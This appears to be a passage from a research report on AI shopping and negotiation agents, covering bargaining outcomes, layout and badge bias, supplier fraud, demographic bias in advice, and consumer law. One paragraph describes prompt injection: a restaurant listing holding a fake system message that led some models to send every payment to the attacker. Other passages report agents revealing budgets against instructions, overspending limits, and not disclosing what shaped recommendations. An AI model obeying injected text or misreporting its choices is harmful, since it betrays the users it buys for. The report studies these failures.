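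An earlier simulation found the same kind of inequality. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, cars and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The table compares a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones, using 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
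|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

A weak agent cost sellers far more than buyers, but the buyer's 2% loss still comes to $600 on a $30,000 car. Project Deal found a larger effect for buyers, even though its two models were of the same generation. One likely reason is that second-hand goods have no standard retail price, which leaves more room for haggling.

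Weak agents also exceeded their spending limits. Each buyer agent had a limit, ranging from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price, and was told to reject anything above it. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its limit in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in less than 5%. Agents overspent only when the limit was below the retail price, so the users affected were those with the least money.

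When users set generous limits, their agents tended to accept the first price below the limit, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. Some agents paid more than the retail price. Typically the seller asked about the budget, the buyer agent revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller raised its price to match. Users would do better to base the limit on what the product should cost than on what they can afford.

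### How order and wording sway a buyer agent

Customers in Bansal and colleagues' market gained less when they had more businesses to choose from, although easier search is supposed to help buyers by giving them more choice. When the keyword search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

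Agents also rarely waited to compare offers. They took the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. This does little harm if the offers are similar, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that it explains part of the loss with longer lists, because a longer list makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first. An agent that asks 70 shops for the price of the kettle and buys from the first to answer will pay $75 on average, the same as a shopper who walks into one shop at random. Sellers would then compete on how fast they reply instead of on price.

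Page layout also affects what an agent chooses. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, and asked three models to pick something suitable for a typical person. The table shows how likely an agent is to choose a product after a single change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The price and position figures are calculated from the paper's estimates.

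| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A badge from the shop swayed the agents towards a product far more than a 10% price cut did, even though the researchers had assigned the badges at random. The agents could not have known this, and on a real site a badge may well be informative. But the shop decides which products get the badge and which go in the top row, so it can steer a buyer's own agent without paying a commission or running its own assistant. The agents did discount open advertising, which readers in the book experiment mostly failed to do.

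The agents also sometimes failed to choose the cheapest product. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o chose a more expensive one in about a quarter of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in about 9%. Larger price gaps led to fewer mistakes.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Telling them to put price first worked better. It made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, so a shopper who states clear priorities is harder to steer. In Bansal and colleagues' market, the stronger models showed almost no position bias when choosing among three identical businesses. This may be because the list was shorter or because the agents could ask each business for more details.

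Sellers can exploit an agent's sensitivity to wording without lying. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the description of one product in each category and told it not to invent features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points. The sellers in *Toolflation* gained in a similar way, though many of their claims were false.

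More recent work suggests that agents resist much ordinary marketing. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, tested eight common promotional tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents the way they influence people. Low-stock warnings and crossed-out "original" prices had mixed or negative effects. These results support Shahidi and colleagues' view that agents will be hard to nudge, but they also give dishonest sellers a stronger reason to fake ratings.

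A cruder attack is prompt injection, hiding text in a listing that an AI system may mistake for instructions. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, one restaurant's description contained a fake system message telling customers' agents to choose it. Another falsely claimed that its rivals were under investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of these attempts, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the attacker. Invented awards and customer numbers also swayed the small models.

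### Suppliers that cheat after the sale

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) is a test of companies' purchasing agents that included fraud an agent can't detect by reading. Each of 18 models ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times, and bought stock from 576 suppliers, of which 152 were frauds. Some frauds inflated their prices and promised discounts that never came. Others charged a normal price and then delivered defective goods, or only 60–70% of the order.

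The share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Frauds made up 26% of the suppliers, so the worst agents did only somewhat better than a buyer who never checks. The shares varied a lot between runs, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Most frauds delivered something, which means not all of the money was lost. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18.5% of its budget with them and still made the largest profit.

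The agents were good at spotting a suspicious pitch. Bogus membership fees cost them money only three times in 90 simulated years. But more than half of the money that reached frauds went to sellers of defective goods, whose messages read like those of honest suppliers. Agents could have used customers' returns to learn to avoid these sellers, but they mostly didn't. Of 1,141 deals with frauds, 943 involved an item that the agent bought from the same supplier more than once. For 17 of the 18 models, frauds took a larger share of deals late in the year than early in the year.

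The simulation did make learning difficult, because stock from different suppliers was mixed and no message identified the supplier of returned goods. A household's agent has a similar problem because it never uses what it buys. It learns that a kettle leaks only if its user complains to it or returns the kettle.

Checking several sources protects a buyer only if the sources are independent. The security company F-Secure describes a fake knitwear shop that advertised a 70% closing sale with a touching story about its owner's retirement. The story was promoted by *Handcraft Weekly*, a supposed publication that was actually a page on the scam shop's own site. An agent that counted sources would have counted the shop and *Handcraft Weekly* separately.

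### When the agent is the lemon

Akerlof's argument also applies to the market for agents. Suppose a strong agent saves its user $2.45 per purchase, as in Project Deal, and costs $1.50 more to run than a weak one. Users would pay the extra $1.50 if they could tell the two apart. If they can't, and half the agents are strong, paying extra buys an expected saving of only about $1.23. Users won't pay $1.50 for that, so companies have no reason to offer the stronger model.

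An agent's loyalty is just as hard for a buyer to see, especially if companies give agents away and earn money from advertising, or bundle them with phones and delivery services. Shahidi and colleagues think companies may do either.

An AI tool's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. In *Can you get a good deal using AI this Black Friday?*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, ChatGPT got the second-lowest score, although almost half of the AI users in the organisation's survey used it.

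Labels might help people choose. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with 330 people and three tasks: spotting skin cancer in pictures, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. Each person made 30 decisions and earned money for every correct one. They could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", were right 15% of the time.

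Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. A low score always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had high scores. The researchers expected people to get about 55% right by themselves, so handing over a decision made sense only if the chosen system was likely to do better.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Right if choosing at random | Right if avoiding low scores | Decisions people handed over | Extra correct answers per ten with scores |
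|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (may be chance) |

People used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad ("lemons"), and they learned little over 30 rounds. The scores hardly changed how often people handed a decision to an AI, but they did help people avoid lemons. With three or six lemons in the pool, this clearly raised the number of correct answers.

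A last group faced nine lemons but could see exactly which system was the good one. For every ten questions, they got about three more right than people who saw only names. The better information helped them choose between AI systems, but they still handed over just 58% of decisions and made the rest themselves, even though the good system was right far more often than they could expect to be.

This experiment did not involve shopping. Participants faced a new set of systems each round, whereas a shopper can keep the same agent for months and get to know it. But participants had the advantage of finding out at once whether each answer was right. A shopper who pays $65 for a folding bike never learns what another agent would have paid, so months of use may teach them very little about price.

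Someone would also have to produce the labels. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards that show how each agent responds to price, ratings, badges and position. These would need frequent updates, because when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one.

### Shops that keep agents out

Even a capable and loyal agent can compare only the shops it has access to. In November 2025, Amazon was blocking OpenAI, Perplexity and Google from automatically collecting its product pages (Fortune, 2025), so their shopping tools could not offer Amazon's products or include its prices in comparisons. Shahidi and colleagues also cite a July 2025 report that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, had set limits on "buy for me" bots. Other platforms rely on their terms of service to restrict bots,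 and some disputes have gone to court.

Losing access to one shop matters little if the shops are similar. An agent that compares ten kettle prices would pay $54.55 on average, compared with $55.00 if it checked nine. The loss is larger when the missing shop is often the cheapest or is the only one that stocks the product, so losing access to a catalogue as large as Amazon's is serious. The user may not notice, because the agent can truthfully report the lowest price it found without mentioning where it couldn't look.

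Amazon's assistant, Rufus, can tell shoppers whether they are getting the best price and buy an item automatically once it reaches a set price. Shahidi and colleagues compare this kind of agent to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Such an agent works smoothly and has access to the platform's data, but it may favour the platform and is no use anywhere else. For now, shoppers who want AI help with Amazon's catalogue may have to use Amazon's assistant.

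Retailers can fairly object that they pay to collect and maintain product information, which outside agents can use without contributing. Shahidi and colleagues worry that platforms will invest less in good data if nobody compensates them, and that strict blocking will stifle competition. The chapter discloses that Andrey Fradkin, one of its five authors, works for Amazon. Agents may also get around a block by imitating a human visitor or running on the user's own computer. A possible compromise is to charge for access. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a feature that lets site owners bill automated visitors for each page.

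A shop can also decline to take part. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. According to *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts*, a post on Crazy Egg's marketing blog, only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants had gone live when OpenAI withdrew the feature in March 2026. The post gives retailers' loss of control as one reason, since a chat window removes the pictures, reviews and add-on offers that help them close a sale.

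A small shop with low prices has much to gain from letting buyers' agents in, because it may otherwise never reach the buyers who use them. A large platform has more reason to refuse. Its customers come anyway, so it gains less from comparison, and it would lose the chance to decide what they see first.

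## Unequal prices, access and portrayal across groups

An average gain or loss can hide large differences between people. Sellers and AI mediators may treat customers differently because of their race, gender, age, income or way of speaking. The mediators may also favour some sellers in their recommendations and ignore others.

Unequal treatment can cause economic or representational harm. Economic harm means a worse price, worse quality or less access, such as when a car dealer asks a Black customer for $1,000 more than a white customer for the same car. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays or displays people or sellers, for example by stereotyping them, demeaning them or leaving them out. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) had AI models suggest products for people of different races and genders,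 and the suggestions differed in wording and product type. The study measured only portrayal because it involved no purchases.

### How a stereotype becomes a price

A stereotype about a group can cost its members money when someone uses it to estimate what they know or will pay. Car dealers call making such estimates "qualifying the buyer". They look at a customer's clothes and current car and ask, for example, whether the customer has visited other dealers. The customer's race and gender can also affect the estimate.

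A dealer may charge one group more without believing that it is richer. Suppose each of ten customers in group A would pay up to $1,000 above the dealer's cost. Of ten customers in group B, seven would pay up to $300 above cost and three up to $2,000, an average of $810. If the dealer must set one final price for each group, the most profitable markup for group A is $1,000, which earns $10,000. For group B, a $300 markup would earn $3,000, while a $2,000 markup earns $6,000 from the three who accept. The dealer therefore sets twice the markup for group B, although its members would pay less on average. *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (Ayres and Siegelman, 1995) uses this argument to explain how Black customers could face higher prices despite having lower average incomes.

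The dealer's estimate may also be wrong. If customers in group B were like those in group A, a dealer who insisted on $2,000 would sell them nothing and would soon notice the mistake. But a dealer who haggles can open at $2,000 and come down. The dealer then loses little more than time by acting on a false stereotype, and occasionally a customer pays the opening price.

Language models have picked up stereotypes about people's wealth. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Black people as lower class 12% of the time, compared with 4% for white people and never for other groups. This is a portrayal by an old model, but an AI mediator that acted on it would be guessing someone's budget from their race. Someone who seems poor may get lower prices when buying but also lower offers when selling.

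### What car dealers quoted

Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to 153 dealerships around Chicago, where they bargained for 306 new cars. Two testers visited each dealership separately, usually within a few days of each other, and asked about the same model. One of them was always a white man. All the testers were around 30, had some college education, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and said they had their own financing. A script fixed their counteroffers, starting at the dealer's estimated cost. None of them knew the study was about discrimination.

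| Tester | First offer, above dealer's cost | Final offer, above dealer's cost | Final offer compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | – |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | $92 more (may be chance) |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $410 more |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,100 more |

In 43.5% of the pairs, the white man's first quote was lower than his counterpart's final quote after a full negotiation. Only five testers were Black men, but Ayres and Siegelman found little sign that results depended on the individual tester.

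Some of the dealers' behaviour suggests they were estimating buyers' reservation prices. They opened at the full sticker price with 9% of the white men and 29% of the other testers. In a consumer survey from those years, 61% of Black respondents and 31% of white respondents thought the sticker price was not negotiable, so dealers may have expected white men to know better. Black testers also did no better with Black salespeople, as they should have if personal dislike had set the prices. But Black testers got no better offers in the suburbs, although travelling that far suggests a willingness to shop around, and dealers made openly hostile remarks about race or gender in about 4% of the tests. Ayres and Siegelman conclude that the data do not strongly support any single explanation.

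The testers bought no cars, so the study measured a difference in quotes. *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination* (Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2001) measured what people paid, using records of 671,468 purchases from 1999 and early 2000. Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2% more than white buyers for identical cars, or almost $500 on average. Differences in income, education and the cost of shopping around explained about 65% of this gap. The unexplained part was 0.8% for Black buyers, or less than $200.

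That remainder is fairer to compare with the Chicago results, since the testers all appeared to have the same class and education, and it is much smaller than the gaps the testers faced. Real buyers can choose their dealer and how they bargain, which may explain part of the difference. The estimate is rough because the records showed how many Black residents a buyer's neighbourhood had, but not whether the buyer was Black. Women paid about $100 more than men. Scott Morton and colleagues also cite a 1996 household survey study by Goldberg that found no significant difference by race.

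### Where automation narrowed the gap

Some of these buyers had used Autobytel, a website that passed their request to a dealer, who contacted them with a price. Among Autobytel users, the extra amount that Black and Hispanic buyers paid fell to an insignificant level, even after Scott Morton and colleagues accounted for internet users not being typical of their groups.

Dealers still received each buyer's name and address, so they could often have guessed the buyer's race. But they could not see the buyer's clothes, body language or the car the buyer arrived in, and buyers could look up the invoice price. Either the hidden cues or the price information could explain the result. A buyer agent can also give buyers the invoice price today, but it may reveal the cues that Autobytel hid, since Alavi and Nozari found that an agent with a profile of its user shops the way that person would.

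In mortgage lending, automation did less to equalise prices. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared American borrowers who posed the same credit risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which cost them an estimated $450 million or more a year.

Fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms, had racial gaps about as large as other lenders' on loans that went to government-sponsored mortgage companies. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, the fintech gap was smaller for mortgages issued in 2009–2015 and for refinancing in 2018–2019. An algorithm can maintain such a gap without data on race. One possible explanation is that it charges more in places where borrowers compare few offers.

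Automation seems to have reduced discrimination more in loan approvals than in loan prices. In a working-paper version of the study, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. A Black applicant could be as likely as a similar white applicant to get a fintech loan and still pay more for it.

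Airbnb's pricing algorithm, which sets the nightly price for hosts who turn it on, narrowed the earnings gap between the Black and white hosts who used it, but the gap between all Black and white hosts grew. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021) reports that before the tool was introduced, white hosts earned $12.16 more per day than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. Hosts who adopted it charged 5.7% less per night but earned 8.6% more per day, and the racial gap among them shrank by 71.3%, to about $3.50. These figures come from actual revenues, but hosts chose whether to adopt the tool.

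Black hosts were 41% less likely to turn the tool on, for reasons that are unclear, according to Tech Brew (2021). White hosts therefore collected more of the benefit. The algorithm did not use race to recommend prices, which may have made its prices less profitable for Black hosts in particular, according to the study. Guests' demand for their properties was lower, so their most profitable price may also have been different.

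### Advice that changes with a name

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), the best-known early test of language models, reversed the roles in the car study by making the named person the seller. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a first offer on a bicycle, car or house, using 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and repeated each question 100 times per name. Given no other details, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers for a bicycle or car when the seller had a name common among Black Americans. It also suggested lower offers to women than to men. Across the study's scenarios, which included hiring and elections as well as purchases, names associated with Black women got the worst results except in sports. In questions about basketball, GPT-4 favoured Black athletes.

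Salinas and colleagues chose the purchase questions to bring out stereotypes about wealth. Some of GPT-4's answers about houses included the explicit assumption that the white seller's neighbourhood would have higher prices per square foot.

When the question included an estimated value for the item, the offers became nearly identical for all names. Descriptions without a value reduced the gaps for bicycles and cars but introduced a racial gap for houses. The model seems to have relied on the name when it had no better guide to the price, so a seller who quotes an independent valuation may get some protection. The study measured differences in the model's output, and nobody made or received these offers.

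Newer name tests give less uniform results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the name in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a reliable difference, and whether the model rated or ranked the cases mattered about as much as changing the name. The same paper cites Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group change a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways. A model that passes a test with names may therefore fail one with another cue. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) examined portrayal rather than prices, and found that six models filling blanks in sentences preferred popular, older and white names, and names that were less stereotypically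 male.

Recent models give men and women different salary advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for, changing only the first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher targets for men. The gap was $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average of $5,820 is a poor guide to any one model. The researchers used only names typical of white Americans.

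The models also ranked 25 terms to negotiate for. They tended to put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men, although the prompts gave no information about anyone's family. These differences closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of how typical each term was of a caregiver or a breadwinner. This portrayal can lead fairly directly to an economic difference, because a woman who uses her bargaining power to get leave she doesn't need may go without stock options she would have wanted. But the study measured only the advice, not what candidates did with it or what they earned.

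No field study seems to have measured how much any group loses to AI negotiators. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* offers some evidence from a trial in which an AI system proposed improvements to deals that pairs of people had reached. Men accepted its proposal 93.0% of the time and women 91.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These rates don't show whether men and women got equally good terms.

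### Dialect and language

A buyer's way of writing can reveal their background even if they give no name. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models, which score possible answers during a language model's training, were biased against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The reward models also discouraged answers in that dialect when the user had written in it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. These results are differences in model output, and none comes from a shop or a negotiation.

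In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), AI buyers and sellers powered by the Chinese model Qwen held 432 negotiations in a simulated market, in English or Korean. The share that ended in agreement differed by about 14 percentage points between the languages, though the true difference could be close to zero. Agreed prices were lower on average in Korean, but that comparison comes without a margin of error and includes only negotiations that reached a deal.

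### Advice that changes with income and age

An agent that works for the buyer can also treat rich and poor users differently. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or emails of 32 invented users and asked for recommendations from a fixed list of flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest gaps, at $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance.

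Some of this may be good service, since a wealthy traveller may well prefer business class. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, although both groups had the same flights to choose from. The gap was about $20 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned that anything besides price had influenced their recommendations.

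Setting a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the user's financial information also removed most of the gap, but hiding other information could widen it. When a user's employment was hidden from GPT-5.5, its insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model gave more weight to the financial details that remained. The study measured differences in output, and no real user spent any money.

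Wealthy users risk overpaying here, but poorer users may miss out on quality. The insurance plans that the models recommended to wealthier users tended to have lower deductibles and wider cover. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found a similar pattern in university advice. The universities that the model Mistral recommended to a "low-class" student had a reputation score 41% lower than those it recommended to a "high-class" student. Scholarships could have made some of the better universities affordable, so a student may have missed the chance to apply because of a guess about income.

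Language models' restaurant advice varied with age and gender as well as income. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, gave five models the same 100 real restaurants in each of 304 American neighbourhoods and asked for ten suggestions for each of 320 invented people. Typical spending at the restaurants suggested for the richest people was more than double that for the poorest. Women got slightly cheaper suggestions than men.

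To test whether this reflected only what people could afford, the researchers gave everyone the same generous budget. The model's suggestions for the richest people still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those for the poorest, and its suggestions for the oldest group cost $12.10 more than those for the youngest. The age gap is less striking because the youngest group was under 18, but the income gap shows that the model kept relying on a stereotype of what rich people like even after users had said how much they wanted to spend. These figures are again for the model's suggestions, not for what people spent at restaurants.

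### Who sees which advertisement

Advertising can limit access before any price comes up, because people who never see an offer can't accept it. This can happen even when no one selects an audience by race or gender. Priyanshu and colleagues note that other data can stand in for a trait the system doesn't directly record. They cite a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of how advertisements for careers in science and technology reached men and women.

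Chatbot advertising could have a similar effect. OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT partly to the topic of the conversation, and *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) cites evidence that people of different socioeconomic status discuss different topics with language models. Richer and poorer users might therefore see ads for different loans or courses even if no system estimated their income. An auditor could test this by recording the ads that appear in conversations typical of each group. The test would show which offers each group sees, but measuring financial losses would require tracking what people then bought.

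### Which sellers AI leaves out

Sellers suffer representational harm when an assistant leaves them out of its answer, and this harm becomes economic when they lose sales as a result. Most research has measured the omissions rather than the lost sales.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. Brands in the top fifth by popularity appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the models search the web did not remove the advantage. Popular brands may be popular because they are good, so the researchers also ran a controlled test in which four models ranked five product pages. Replacing the real brand with an invented one on an otherwise unchanged page lowered its rank.

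Rewriting the page to appeal to AI systems barely helped. The rewrites Allouah and colleagues tested worked somewhat better, but most also made no significant difference. A new company probably can't make up for an unknown name with better wording.

However, a better product may be enough to overcome a known brand's advantage. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose known brands nearly every time when the products were otherwise identical, but the advantage disappeared as soon as the models could detect any difference in quality. This is more encouraging for a newcomer with a measurable improvement, such as longer battery life, than for one selling a similar product at a similar price.

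*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models often left out even big, established brands. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, they tended to favour premium brands over mass-market ones. A missing brand could appear when the question named a buyer's needs, so the models had information about some brands that they did not mention.

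A seller's country also affects whether AI models name it. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three models more than 2,000 questions on topics such as hotels, electric cars and running shoes. GPT and Gemini clearly favoured American names, whatever type of customer was asking, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. But the language of the question can reverse the result. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a model mostly named global suppliers when asked in English, but named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. A model may therefore name a small firm to local customers but not to foreign ones.

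All of these studies measured differences in output. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that in most research on AI recommendations, researchers write the questions themselves and send them through developer interfaces, so the results may not match what shoppers see in the public apps.

In the restaurant study, a model on average never recommended 41.5% of the restaurants on its list to any of the 320 invented people. Random selection would have included nearly every restaurant at least once. All five models left out the same 18.8% of restaurants, about nine times the share expected if their omissions were unrelated, so switching models would often not help a restaurant that one model left out.

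Chen and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people took one in ten of their restaurant choices from these models. Independent restaurants would gain about $14,300 a year each on average, while a McDonald's would lose about $42,400. This goes against the idea that AI always favours big brands, but not every independent would gain. Any restaurant that the models never recommend loses 10% of its visits in the simulation. These figures are projections, and the researchers did not observe any change in real spending.

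The number of online reviews predicted a recommendation far better than the rating did. A good new restaurant with few reviews could therefore lose customers to a better-known one, and would then collect reviews more slowly.

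## Who is answerable in law

An AI mediator cannot pay damages or a fine, so the law has to treat its words and purchases as those of a person or a company. Courts have decided few cases about such systems, so most of the answers come from consumer and contract law written for human salespeople, websites and simple ordering software. Those rules protect a buyer much better against a false statement than against a poor bargain.

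### A seller agent states a false fact

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation. The claim had five parts, and Moffatt had to show that each was more likely than not:

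- the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it
- relying on it caused a loss

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare with taxes. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its rulings do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to a seller's AI agent that invents a product feature.

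Some rules do not require carelessness. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, the commission must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, but it need not show intent. Buyers cannot sue under this act, but many can use state consumer laws or warranty law. Under warranty law, a seller's factual claim about goods, such as "waterproof to ten metres", can become a promise even if the seller never meant it as one. General praise such as "a great watch" usually doesn't count as a factual claim.

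The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false information that is likely to change an average consumer's decision. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a travel company whose brochure wrongly promised exclusive access to certain hotels. The company had taken care to secure those rooms by contract, but the court held that a misleading statement is unfair whether or not the trader was diligent. A seller therefore could not excuse a chatbot's false claim by showing that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly.

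Britain's Competition and Markets Authority similarly holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). Breaking consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The authority also tells businesses to check agents before and after launch and to correct them quickly. Its guidance interprets existing law and creates no new offence.

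### A shopping assistant hides a commission

When an assistant recommends a product because the product's maker pays for the sale, the assistant's operator is the natural defendant. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the failure to disclose the payment as a deceptive omission. It would have to show that reasonable shoppers thought the advice was neutral and that knowing about the payment would have mattered to them. The travel assistants that promoted a flight at twice the price without mentioning the sponsor come close to this kind of omission.

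EU law makes a violation easier to prove. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists some practices that are always unfair, including giving search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for an advertisement or a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology is used, so it probably covers a chatbot's list of suggestions. A regulator would need to prove the payment and the missing disclosure, but not that they changed any shopper's choice.

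In one CMA example, a business whose AI agent finds customers the cheapest deals should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. This disclosure would also help when shops keep agents out, because users would at least learn which shops the agent had not searched.

It is harder to act against a commission that the operator does disclose. Labels barely protected readers in the book experiment, yet an operator that uses them has met most of these requirements. Two other rules could still apply, but both require proof of harm:

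- US law treats a practice as *unfair* if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An operator would reply that anyone could have avoided the expensive flight by checking another website.
- The EU's AI Act has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same result.

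The AI Act's ban has a harm requirement, so it probably would not cover an assistant that recommends a free book that suits the reader about as well as any other. It is much more likely to cover an assistant that promotes payday loans to someone in financial distress, as models did in one experiment.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and similar practices, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

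### A retailer prices on personal data

Personalised pricing is generally legal unless it breaks a specific rule, such as a ban on discrimination. Since May 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers before they buy if automated decision-making personalised the price. Sellers do not have to say whether the price is higher or lower than usual. The rule does not cover prices that change only with demand or the time of day.

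American states have moved from requiring disclosure of surveillance pricing towards banning it, although Smalley (2026) notes in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that public evidence of the practice is limited. The table lists the main laws. The middle three entries draw on FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), a comparison by a privacy think tank.

| Law | What it covers | Main rule | Who enforces it | Status in early December 2026 |
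|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Most consumer goods and services | Notice beside a personalised price | Attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
| Maryland | Untaxed food from large shops and delivery services | No higher prices based on personal data | Attorney general | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail goods and restaurant delivery | No customised prices, apart from openly advertised discounts and some cost differences | Attorney general | Starts February 2027 |
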